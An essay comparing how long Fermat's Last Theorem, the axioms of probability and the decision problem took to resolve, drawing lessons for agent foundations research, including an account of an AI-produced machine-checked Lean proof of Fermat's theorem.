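Wiles's strategy was roughly to match a curve's numbers with a modular form's coefficients one power of 3 at a time. Two whole numbers are equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by every power of 3. A theorem that Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved by 1981 supplied the match for 3 itself in most cases. Wiles had spent several months on powers of 2 before he realized he could use this theorem. When it did not apply, he used the prime 5 instead, along with a second curve that he could already prove modular.

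The hard part was getting from 3 to higher powers of 3. One algebraic object described all the permissible ways of extending the data for 3, and another described only the extensions that come from modular forms. Wiles needed to show the two were the same, but the techniques he knew best did not work. The turning point came in the spring of 1991, when he found that he could settle the question by comparing two invariants. The idea came partly from an algebra paper that had struck him years earlier.

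Wiles had some help even in this period. Barry Mazur had developed the theory of such extensions in the 1980s, and in 1989 Wiles asked his student Ravi Ramakrishna to prove a part of it he needed. Ramakrishna finished in 1991.

Wiles announced the proof on June 23, 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge. That summer his colleague Nick Katz, who was checking the argument, asked about a step that turned out to need an upper bound Wiles had not established. Wiles worked on the problem for about a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and came close to giving up. In September 1994 he saw that an approach he had discarded would repair the proof. It appeared in May 1995, with part of the argument in a joint paper with Taylor.

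### How long it took

Fermat's Last Theorem took about 358 years to prove, from Fermat's margin note to publication. The tools became available with Ribet's theorem in 1986, about eight years before the repair of Wiles's proof in 1994. The final effort, mostly by Wiles alone, also took about eight years because he began immediately after Ribet's theorem, which nobody could have counted on.

The figure for the tools is the most open to dispute. Ribet showed that proving enough of the modularity conjecture would suffice, but his theorem gave no method for proving it. If the last major idea Wiles took from others was Mazur's theory of extensions, the gap was a year or two shorter. Wiles also had to invent much of what he needed. One could also treat the modularity conjecture as the real problem, in which case the semistable part took about 39 years from Taniyama's first version.

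By any of these counts, the methods needed to solve the problem did not exist for most of the 358 years. An observer in 1985 who knew only the problem's age would probably have expected it to stay open for a very long time, but it was solved about nine years later. Experts were also too pessimistic about the modularity conjecture.

Mathematicians had built much of the necessary theory for other reasons. Taniyama and Shimura were not working on Fermat's Last Theorem, and neither was Mazur, whose 1977 and 1978 results on elliptic curves became part of the proof. The philosopher Colin McLarty writes that Mazur "was not aiming at FLT per se" and was interested in bringing geometry into arithmetic more generally. But Rubin and Silverberg credit direct attempts to prove the theorem with much of modern number theory, and Kummer's work is a good example.

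A defender of agent foundations can therefore reasonably argue that ten years without answers may mean only that some necessary theory is missing. But this example doesn't show that the theory will arrive. It also doesn't show that working directly on the central questions is the best way to get it, since the decisive link to Fermat came from people studying elliptic curves.

The comparison is limited mainly because Fermat's statement never needed reformulating, and Euler, Kummer and Wiles were all trying to prove the same thing. Some formalization did happen, as when Shimura sharpened Taniyama's problems and Serre made Frey's idea precise. But Serre could judge his version by whether it led to Fermat's theorem, while someone proposing a theory of logical counterfactuals has no agreed statement to judge it by.

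### The machine-checked proof

In 2024 Buzzard, of Imperial College London, began leading a project to write a proof of the theorem in Lean. A published proof skips steps that experts consider obvious, but a Lean proof must include every step, along with proofs of the earlier results it relies on. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million, for which he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard says he spent most of 2025 working with others on a single result that mathematicians had known since the 1960s.

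On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run from August 7 to August 17. People wrote the theorem's one-line statement and occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no other mathematics.

Earlier attempts had failed because the many copies of Claude lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. It keeps a tree of statements linked by proofs, so AI agents can see what still needs proving and work on different parts at once. The run generated about six billion tokens, which are small chunks of text. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost at $300,000 at list prices, though Anthropic used an internal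 model and its actual cost is unknown.

The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It follows Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. Buzzard explains in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this part covers only prime exponents from 17 upward. An earlier machine-checked proof for Kummer's regular primes covers the smaller ones.

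Prove2Me checks each theorem separately and assumes that any other theorems used in its proof are correct. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on an unfinished step or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The team also ran two outside checking programs. One confirmed that the proof was of the intended statement and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. The other was an independent version of the kernel. Buzzard compiled the code and ran the first of these checking programs himself, and reported that "it checks out".

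Days later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean appear to accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. Exploiting the bug, which was outside the kernel, required an extra axiom that Lean's compiler can be trusted. Claude's proof does not use that axiom, so the bug is no reason to doubt it.

Buzzard wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the result, since he was already 99.9 percent sure the proof was correct. He thought they learn much more about what AI can now check. But the result "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The code is also hard to reuse. It proves the theorems of Ribet, Mazur and others only in the restricted forms it needs, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files also appear word for word in another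 file. Buzzard is continuing his own project, which is meant to add general theory to Mathlib and provide a readable guide to the modern proof.

Claude had a published proof to follow, so its 11 days are not comparable with Wiles's eight years. But they show how quickly estimates for this kind of work can become outdated. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step, which they had estimated would take weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes.

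Claude also had to define many objects that Mathlib lacked, such as modular curves and their Jacobians. Lean could not check whether these definitions were right, but a mistake in them could not have changed what the proof established, because the statement of Fermat's theorem mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A mistake might still have made the proof harder to find or less useful. Agent foundations lacks this safeguard because the result is often the definition itself.

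## The foundations of probability

The search for foundations of probability ended mostly in definitions, so it resembles agent foundations more than Fermat's Last Theorem does. People could calculate odds correctly by 1654, but mathematicians had no agreed axioms for those calculations until Andrei Kolmogorov published six in 1933. People still disagree about what a probability means.

### Equally likely cases

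In the summer of 1654 Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged letters about how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they have to stop a game early. Suppose each player has put in 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the first to win three points takes all 64. If they stop when the first player has two points and the second has one, Pascal reasoned, one more round would either win the first player 64 or leave the two level, with 32 each. The first player is sure of 32 either way, and each player has an equal chance at the other 32, so the fair division is 48 and 16. If the score is two to nothing, the next round would either win the first player 64 or lead to the two-to-one position, which is worth 48, so the first player should get 56.

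Luca Pacioli had already printed the problem in 1494, according to Utah State University's *The Problem of Points*, and Gerolamo Cardano had tried to solve it in the sixteenth century.

Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and Abraham de Moivre in 1718 defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of equally likely cases. This definition lasted for the next two centuries. De Moivre derived two rules by counting cases. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Bernoulli also proved that in a long enough run of independent trials, an event's frequency is very likely to be close to its probability, so people could estimate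 unknown probabilities from records.

The weak point was the phrase "equally likely", which already contains the idea of probability. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) states Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle of insufficient reason as a rule to assign equal probabilities to possibilities about which we are equally ignorant. This works for a die because everyone lists the same six cases, but it can give conflicting probabilities when there are several natural ways to list the possibilities.

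### Bertrand's paradox

In a textbook of 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. Someone then draws a chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) at random. How likely is this line to be longer than the triangle's sides? Bertrand found three answers:

1. Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
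2. Pick a random radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
3. Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

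All three calculations are correct. The question is incomplete because "at random" does not specify how to choose the chord. If someone specifies a procedure, such as spinning a pointer twice to pick the two endpoints, the question has a single answer.

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes nevertheless argued that the original question has a right answer. Bertrand did not mention the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on either, and that this leaves only 1/2. But Drory showed in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) that the same principle can also give the other two answers. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with Laplace's principle.

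### What measure theory supplied

By 1900 many mathematicians were unhappy with this situation. *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's “Grundbegriffe”* (2026) argues that they most lacked a mathematical meaning for the word "probability". In his sixth problem, Hilbert asked for axioms for physics and named probability as one of the first subjects to treat. His model was Georg Bohlmann, who had called the addition and multiplication rules axioms in his lectures on life insurance. The problem was still open in 1912, when Henri Poincaré wrote that "one can hardly give a satisfactory definition of probability".

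According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), the main tool came from another part of mathematics. In the 1890s Émile Borel was studying infinite series and needed to know how much of a curve certain scattered points take up. He extended the idea of length from intervals to much more complicated sets, and Henri Lebesgue soon built a theory of integration on this. The key property is countable additivity. If a set is made up of infinitely many separate pieces that can be listed as first, second, third and so on, the lengths of the pieces must add up to the length of the whole, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1.

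In 1909 Borel used these ideas to study coin tossing. His strong law of large numbers states that if a fair coin is tossed forever, the fraction of heads settles to 1/2 with probability 1. Counting equally likely cases can't establish this, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of tosses. But each sequence corresponds to a binary number between 0 and 1, with a 1 for each head and a 0 for each tail. The probability of a set of sequences is then the length of the matching set of numbers. Borel knew this method but distrusted it, partly because he was unwilling to assume countable additivity for probabilities. His own proof was imperfect, and others soon supplied rigorous ones.

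Lebesgue's theory still dealt with lengths, areas and volumes. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet pointed out that much of its reasoning did not depend on geometry and would work for any set, even a set of functions. Shafer and Vovk think it likely that he had probability in mind. But Fréchet regarded probability as an application of mathematics, so he did not see himself as giving axioms for it.

### The people who came close

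Richard von Mises proposed the main rival theory in 1919. He defined probability using a "collective", an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions. The frequency of each outcome must approach a fixed number, which is its probability. It must also approach the same number in any subsequence that a gambler could select without knowing future outcomes. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on meets the first condition but fails the second, because a gambler could select only the odd-numbered tosses, which are all heads.

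At a conference in Geneva in 1937, several leading mathematicians spoke against collectives as a foundation, and apparently nobody defended them. Jean Ville gave a decisive objection in 1939. Von Mises had considered only gamblers who choose when to bet, but a gambler can also vary the size of the bet and the outcome to bet on. Such a gambler can exploit some collectives, including one Ville constructed in which heads never fall behind tails.

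Others came closer to Kolmogorov's solution:

- Rudolf Laemmel (1904) treated the two classical rules as axioms, but he stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and did not explain what "independent" meant.
- Ugo Broggi (1907), a student of Hilbert's, wrongly claimed that the addition rule for two events implies countable additivity.
- Sergei Bernstein (1917) gave axioms for the probabilities of propositions, which English-speaking researchers mostly ignored.
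- Evgeny Slutsky (1922) saw that the mathematics did not need equally likely cases. It needed only numbers that add up correctly when a case is split into smaller ones. He thought this theory should not be called probability and named the numbers "valences".
- Hugo Steinhaus (1923) gave axioms that included countable additivity, but only for an endless series of coin tosses.
- Stanisław Ulam announced axioms for abstract spaces in 1932, in joint work with Zbigniew Łomnicki. Francesco Cantelli published his own abstract theory the same year.

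Kolmogorov sketched a general theory of measure in 1927. Shafer and Vovk find the mathematical core of his later book in that sketch, but he then treated probability as only one example of the theory.

In the preface to *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950), the English translation of his 1933 book, Kolmogorov wrote that some mathematicians had known the general approach for some time, but that a complete account was missing. Fréchet said in 1937 that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring the ideas together and take responsibility for declaring that the theory needed nothing more.

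### Kolmogorov's axioms

Kolmogorov begins with a set E of everything that could happen, such as the six faces of a die. An event is a set of outcomes, so "the roll is even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. There are six axioms:

1. If A and B are events, then so are "A or B", "A and B" and "A but not B".
2. E is an event.
3. Every event A has a probability P(A), which is a number greater than or equal to 0.
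4. P(E) = 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
6. If each event in the sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) approaches 0 as n grows.

Given the first five axioms, the sixth is equivalent to countable additivity. It rules out picking a whole number at random with every number equally likely, which the first five allow. Each number would need probability 0, since otherwise the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1. Let Aₙ be the event that the number is greater than n. No number is greater than every n, so the sixth axiom requires P(Aₙ) to approach 0. But Aₙ leaves out only finitely many numbers, each with probability 0, so P(Aₙ) is always 1. Kolmogorov adopted the sixth axiom because researchers had found it "expedient", and did not claim that experience supports it.

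The axioms do not determine which probabilities to use. Bertrand's three methods are three different choices of P for the same set of chords, and his question is incomplete until someone chooses one.

#### Conditions with probability zero

When P(A) is greater than 0, the conditional probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). This formula is undefined when P(A) is 0, which is common with continuous quantities. For example, a random point on a globe has probability 0 of lying on any particular circle.

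Suppose someone nevertheless learns that the point lies on a particular circle through both poles. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator depends on how they learned this. If they measured the point's longitude, the natural approximation to the circle is a pair of thin wedges between neighboring meridians. The wedges are widest at the equator, and half of their area is within 30 degrees of it, so the probability is 1/2. If they instead measured the point's distance from the plane containing the circle, the natural approximation is a thin band of constant width. A third of the band is within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability is 1/3.

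Borel had used wedges of this kind in 1909 to explain a similar paradox of Bertrand's. Kolmogorov's general rule was to treat a condition with probability 0 as one of a family of conditions, such as all the circles through the poles. The conditional probabilities must then average to the ordinary ones over every part of the family that has positive probability. A theorem Otton Nikodym published in 1930 guarantees that such conditional probabilities exist and that they are unique except on a part of the family with total probability 0.

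### What a probability means

Kolmogorov spent only about two pages on how his axioms relate to the world. He wrote that when an experiment can be repeated as often as people like, an event's frequency in a long series of repetitions should be close to its probability, and an event with a very small probability should not happen on a single try. Few later authors took up this account. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2018) reports that by 1963 Kolmogorov was complaining that the success of the axioms had made many mathematicians lose interest in how probability applies to anything. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) argues that one of his remarks about the real world, on whether an event with probability 0 can happen in a long series of trials, fits his first five axioms but conflicts with the sixth.

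Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, argued that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person will accept. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 but will be worth exactly $1 together. A person can avoid such sure losses only if their betting prices follow the ordinary rules of probability. This account covers events that happen only once, but two people can follow all the rules and still disagree about the chance of rain. De Finetti also disputed countable additivity, so even the list of axioms depends partly on what one takes probability to be.

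Mathematicians later returned to von Mises's question of what makes a sequence random. In the 1960s Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a finite sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating heads and tails, but most sequences of that length have no program much shorter than the sequence itself. Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. Claus-Peter Schnorr then connected such definitions with betting strategies like those Ville had used against von Mises. In the preface to a 1974 edition of his book, Kolmogorov referred readers to his papers on this subject for a new account of how probability relates to reality.

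### How long it took

The usual figure is 279 years, from the letters of 1654 to the book of 1933, but other starting points are reasonable.

| Measure | Starting point | Years to 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since posed | Pacioli prints the problem of dividing the stakes, 1494 | 439 |
| | Fermat and Pascal's letters, 1654 | 279 |
| | Hilbert's call for axioms, 1900 | 33 |
| Time since the tools existed | Borel's strong law, 1909 | 24 |
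| | Fréchet's abstract integration, 1915 | 18 |
| | Nikodym's theorem, 1930 | 3 |
| Final effort | Kolmogorov's sketch of a general theory, 1927 | 6 |
| | Kolmogorov starts writing the book, October 1932 | about 0.5 |

It is hard to say when the problem was posed because the question changed. Fermat and Pascal wanted to divide stakes fairly, and they succeeded within months. Hilbert's request for axioms was the first clear statement of the problem that Kolmogorov solved, so most of the 279 years passed before that problem was clearly posed. The end date is also uncertain because acceptance was slow. Mark Kac, then a student in Lwów, recalled being "frightened away by its abstractness" when he looked at Kolmogorov's book. Its framework became generally accepted only after Joseph Doob extended it in 1953 to processes that unfold over time, and using that date would add 20 years.

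Fréchet thought that all the tools needed for the foundations of probability were available in 1909. Kolmogorov credited Fréchet with separating the theory of integration from geometry, which suggests a date of 1915, and his own treatment of conditional probability also needed Nikodym's theorem.

The final effort is just as hard to identify. Kolmogorov started writing on October 26, 1932, and dated the preface Easter 1933. But Vovk reports that much of the first chapter came from notes for lectures in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the book mostly organized ideas that Kolmogorov and others already had. The final effort is easier to identify for Fermat's Last Theorem, because Wiles had to repair a specific step.

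### Practice before foundations

People used probability before it had axioms. Insurers used it to price life insurance, and in the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann used it to explain why processes that dissipate energy don't run backward. British statisticians built much of modern statistics while paying little attention to foundations. In the early 1920s, Norbert Wiener worked out probabilities for the random motion of small particles. In probability, much of the engineering came before the foundations, whereas MIRI in 2013 described progress as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering.

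This history suggests that people can build very capable AI without a theory of agents, as they have been doing. MIRI itself thought that neural network researchers could probably have gotten quite far without a formal understanding of probability.

It is much weaker evidence that they can do so safely. People who used probability before 1933 already had the right rules for ordinary problems. Kolmogorov's axioms kept the addition and multiplication rules and left the odds at dice unchanged. They made the most difference for infinite and continuous cases, which insurers rarely dealt with. Nobody knows whether today's informal ideas about goals and beliefs are as reliable for very capable AI systems as De Moivre's rules were for insurance.

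Insurers could also learn from their mistakes, since a company that set its prices too low would lose money and could then raise them. MIRI's case for working on theory first depends on the claim that trial and error won't be enough for AI much smarter than people. If that claim is wrong, and people can notice and correct such systems' mistakes in time, then probability is an encouraging precedent for building AI before working out the theory.

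### The gap that logical uncertainty exposes

The problem with uncomputed digits of pi comes from Kolmogorov's axioms. A provable statement is true in every possible outcome, so as an event it is the whole set E, which has probability 1 under the axioms.

Kolmogorov allowed E to be any set and included in it all the outcomes "we regard a priori as possible", so a reasoner unsure of a digit could list the ten digits as outcomes and give each a probability of 1/10. This works for a single digit but becomes difficult when statements are logically connected. Kolmogorov's axioms require B to be at least as probable as A whenever B follows from A. A reasoner that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, however long the proof. It can avoid this only by letting E include impossible outcomes, in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and some theorem is false.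 Kolmogorov's axioms do not determine how much probability to give these outcomes, or how to remove it as the reasoner finds proofs.

The betting argument has a similar gap. Someone who has computed the digit can make a sure profit from a person who prices the bet at 10 cents, even though that is a sensible price for a person who hasn't computed it. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with logical induction, which protects the reasoner only against traders with limited computing time and satisfies the ordinary rules only in the long run.

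Kolmogorov could check his axioms against two rules that had been in use since 1718. Researchers studying logical uncertainty have a similar advantage, because a good theory should agree with ordinary probability once the reasoner has worked out the relevant consequences. Logical counterfactuals are harder in this respect, because there is no accepted method for calculating them that a new theory would have to match.

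## Computability and the decision problem

Hilbert's decision problem took only eight years to resolve, while his request for axioms for probability took 33. Both required new definitions. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides whether any given logical statement is valid. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists.

A statement is valid if it is true whatever its terms refer to. "If there is someone everybody loves, then everybody loves someone" is valid, but the reverse is not, because each person might love someone different. Hilbert and Ackermann's question, known as the decision problem, concerned first-order logic, which builds statements from properties and relations using words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some". A theorem follows from a list of axioms if the statement "if the axioms are true, then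 so is the theorem" is valid, so a procedure for deciding validity would have settled many mathematical questions.

### Before 1928

The idea of settling questions by calculation is much older. In 1685 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a method as mechanical as multiplication that would let people in a dispute say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right. He had built a calculating machine, but he lacked an exact language for reasoning. Gottlob Frege supplied most of one in 1879 with a notation that could handle "every" and "some". Around 1903 Charles Sanders Peirce found a procedure for statements that use only words like "and", "or" and "not". He looked for one that covered the rest of first-order logic but failed to find it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997).

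Hilbert's program in the 1920s was to base all of mathematics on axioms and prove, by elementary methods, that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. His student Heinrich Behmann gave the decision problem its name in a 1921 lecture. Behmann wanted rules that would fix every step of the calculation in advance, "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation". He expected a solution to turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 lecture on the decision problem* (Mancosu and Zach, 2015) points out that John von Neumann doubted for this reason that anyone could find such a procedure, and that Hermann Weyl was sure nobody would.

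Hilbert and Ackermann expected to find a decision procedure, and they had some reason to. Behmann had already solved the problem for statements about properties alone, with no relations between objects. Hilbert and Paul Bernays outlined the usual textbook method for this case in the winter of 1922–23. Suppose a statement mentions three properties. Objects can differ only in which of the three they have, so there are at most eight kinds of object. If the statement is false in any possible world, it is also false in one with at most eight objects, and a person can check all of those. The method fails for relations such as "is greater than", because some statements about relations are false only in worlds with infinitely many objects. But other logicians kept finding procedures for further special cases.

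In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems that ended Hilbert's program in its original form. He assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement of arithmetic that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. If the axioms proved it, it would be false, so axioms that prove only true statements can't prove it. This is the first incompleteness theorem, and it applies to any consistent axioms that include basic arithmetic and that a procedure can list. The second incompleteness theorem is that such axioms can't prove their own consistency.

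Gödel's theorems did not answer the decision problem. If the axioms had proved or disproved every statement, a machine could have listed all possible proofs until it found a proof or disproof of the statement in question. Gödel showed that this search would sometimes go on forever, but there might still have been a different procedure for telling which statements have proofs.

### Why a definition had to come first

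A mathematician can show that a procedure exists by describing one. Behmann did this for his special case, and nobody needed a definition of "mechanical" to see that his method qualified. But proving that no procedure exists requires an exact definition of what counts as one, because the proof has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of.

Hilbert saw part of the need by 1917, when he called in a lecture for mathematicians to study the concept of deciding a question in a finite number of operations. But neither Behmann's lecture nor the partial solutions of the 1920s analyzed that concept.

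The definition also had to be convincing on its own. A critic could have dismissed an impossibility proof whose definition of "procedure" left out some method that people use. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (2020) notes that Church and Turing had independent reasons for the definitions they relied on.

### Turing's argument

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) begins by defining a machine. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of instructions specifies what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

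Turing's first example is a machine with four states, which it cycles through in order. It writes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 3, and it ends every step by moving one square right. It therefore writes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on every other square.

The second step is to treat machines as data. Turing wrote each table as a string of letters and replaced the letters with digits, so every machine has a number. The number for the four-state machine has 47 digits. He then designed a universal machine, which starts with another machine's description on its tape and does what that machine would do. It repeatedly looks up the instruction for that machine's current state and symbol and carries it out. A machine can therefore take another machine's description as input, or even its own.

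The third step is to find a problem about machines that no machine can solve. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine will eventually stop. Running the machine settles the question only if it stops, because a machine that is still going after a million steps might stop on the next one.

Suppose a machine H could correctly determine, from a description of any machine and its input, whether that machine eventually stops. Someone could then build another machine, D, that uses H as a part. When D receives the description of a machine M, it uses H to determine whether M would stop if given its own description as input. D then loops forever if M would stop, and stops if M would not.

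If D is given its own description, it runs forever when H outputs that D will stop, and it stops when H outputs that D will run forever. H is wrong in both cases. Since D would be easy to build from H, H cannot exist.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that this argument is not in Turing's paper. Stephen Kleene published a version of it in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number, so he first asked whether a machine could determine which other machines would never stop printing digits.

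If a machine could determine which machines print digits forever, Turing could use it to build another that goes through all of those machines in order, copying the first digit of the first machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on. Eventually the new machine would reach its own description. The digit it had to copy would then be the one it was about to write, so it would get stuck, even though it was supposed to print digits forever.

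Turing used this to prove that no machine can decide whether another machine will ever print a 0. Hamkins and Nenu consider this question almost identical to the halting problem, since anyone can modify a machine to print a special symbol just before it stops. The argument about H and D also works for printing if D prints a 0 only when the answer is no.

The last step extends the result to logic. For any machine M, Turing showed how to write a first-order logic statement that means "if a machine starts with a blank tape and follows M's table, then at some point there is a 0 on the tape". If M prints a 0 at step 500, for example, working through the 500 steps one at a time proves the statement. If M never prints a 0, the statement has no proof, because only valid statements can be proved and this one is false when read as a description of M.

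So the statement has a proof exactly when M prints a 0. A procedure for deciding which statements have proofs would also decide which machines print a 0, and no procedure can do that. Gödel had shown in 1929 that the valid statements of first-order logic are exactly the ones that have proofs, so the answer to Hilbert and Ackermann's question is that no procedure can decide validity either.

### Why people accepted the definition

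Turing proved that no machine of his kind solves the decision problem. The conclusion that no procedure solves it depends on a further claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis, that his machines can carry out any procedure a person could follow mechanically. Nobody can prove this claim in the ordinary way, because the idea of a procedure a person could follow mechanically is informal.

One argument for the Church-Turing thesis is that several people reached equivalent definitions by different routes. Church's version, which he developed with Kleene in Princeton, defined calculation as repeated substitution in formulas. At first they did not expect it to cover every calculation. In 1932 Church was nearly convinced that it could not even express subtracting 1, until Kleene, at the dentist's office, worked out how to do it. After that, they were able to express every calculation they tried,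 and Church began to suspect that the definition covered them all.

Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that he would prove that his own definition included any better one Gödel offered. In 1934 Gödel presented a definition based on systems of equations, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, and Church and Kleene proved that it was equivalent to Church's. In August 1936 Turing added a proof that his machines were equivalent too. Emil Post published a very similar kind of machine that year and correctly predicted that it would also be equivalent.

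Robin Gandy, a logician who had been Turing's student, called this agreement "confluence" in his 1988 essay "The Confluence of Ideas in 1936". The agreement is good evidence that the definitions describe something that doesn't depend on one person's notation. But Church, Kleene and Gödel knew one another's work, so they were not fully independent. Equivalent definitions might also all leave out the same thing.

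When Gödel presented his own definition of computability in 1934, he was not convinced that it covered every possible calculation, according to Chen (2026), *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*. He seems not to have accepted that Church's definition covered everything until he saw Turing's.

Turing added an analysis of a person doing a calculation. In 1936 a "computer" was usually someone who calculated for a living. Turing imagined this person working on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and asked what they could do in a single step. They can use only a finite number of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. They can take in only a few squares at a glance. Turing pointed out that nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He argued that the person also has only a finite number of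 relevant states of mind.

Turing gave another version of the argument for readers who disliked talk of states of mind. The person could stop after every step, leave a note explaining how to continue, and forget everything, so that the note replaces the state of mind. In both versions a machine can replace the person, because each step depends only on a limited amount of information and makes only a small change.

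Gandy stressed that Turing had analyzed human calculation, and objected when Max Newman, whose lectures had introduced Turing to the problem, described the work as an analysis of computing machines in general (*Turing*, Routledge Encyclopaedia of The Philosophy of Science, 2002). Turing admitted that all arguments for his definition were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Church nevertheless wrote in 1937 that Turing's definition had the advantage that its correctness was immediately evident. Post was more cautious about Church's version, which he called a "working hypothesis" that needed continual verification.

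Another definition in Turing's paper did need repair. He called a real number computable if a machine can print its digits one by one. But suppose a machine has to add two such numbers, which begin 0.222 and 0.777. If the pattern continues, the sum begins 0.999, but if a later pair of digits adds up to 10 or more, the sum may begin with 1. The machine might wait forever before it could safely print the first digit. Turing noticed the problem and published a correction. Mathematicians now ask the machine for closer and closer approximations with a known limit on the error, which makes addition possible. They could see the flaw in the first version because they already knew they wanted to add the numbers.

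Both kinds of evidence could help agent foundations. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents and Eisenstat's condensation address the same question about concepts, so a proof that they lead to the same answer would be a small case of confluence. Gödel's reaction suggests that such a proof might not be enough without an analysis of agents as persuasive as Turing's analysis of a clerk with a pencil. That analysis is harder to produce because people agree much less about what having a goal means than about what following a rule means.

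### Hilbert's tenth problem

Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Here too, mathematicians had to define "procedure" before they could prove that none exists. The proof still took until 1970, 34 years after the definition.

The difficulty was carrying Turing's result over to equations. A machine is fairly easy to describe in first-order logic, which can express ideas such as "at every step", but a polynomial equation has only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

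Around 1950 Davis conjectured that for every set of whole numbers a machine can list, some equation picks out the same set. The equation x² = n, for example, picks out the perfect squares, because it has a whole-number solution for x exactly when n is a perfect square. One set a machine can list contains the numbers of all the machines that eventually stop, since a universal machine can run every machine a few steps at a time and list each one when it stops. If the conjecture was true, a procedure for solving Hilbert's problem would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure could exist.

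In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved a version of the conjecture for equations in which unknowns can also be exponents, as in 2ˣ. The remaining step was to express exponents using ordinary polynomials. Robinson had shown in the early 1950s that a single polynomial equation whose solutions grow roughly exponentially would be enough. Yuri Matiyasevich found one in 1970, using the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it).

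The tenth problem therefore took 70 years to resolve after Hilbert posed it, including the nine after the 1961 theorem, which was arguably the last major tool. This is a reason not to assume that the rest of agent foundations will follow quickly once someone finds the right definition. The definition that answered the decision problem within months was only a starting point for the tenth problem, which was 36 years old by then and took another 34 to resolve.

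### How long the decision problem took

The decision problem was settled eight years after Hilbert and Ackermann's book, 15 years after Behmann's lecture, and 33 years after Peirce's search. The question of what a procedure is most closely resembles the questions in agent foundations. It was 19 years old by then, if it began with Hilbert's lecture of 1917.

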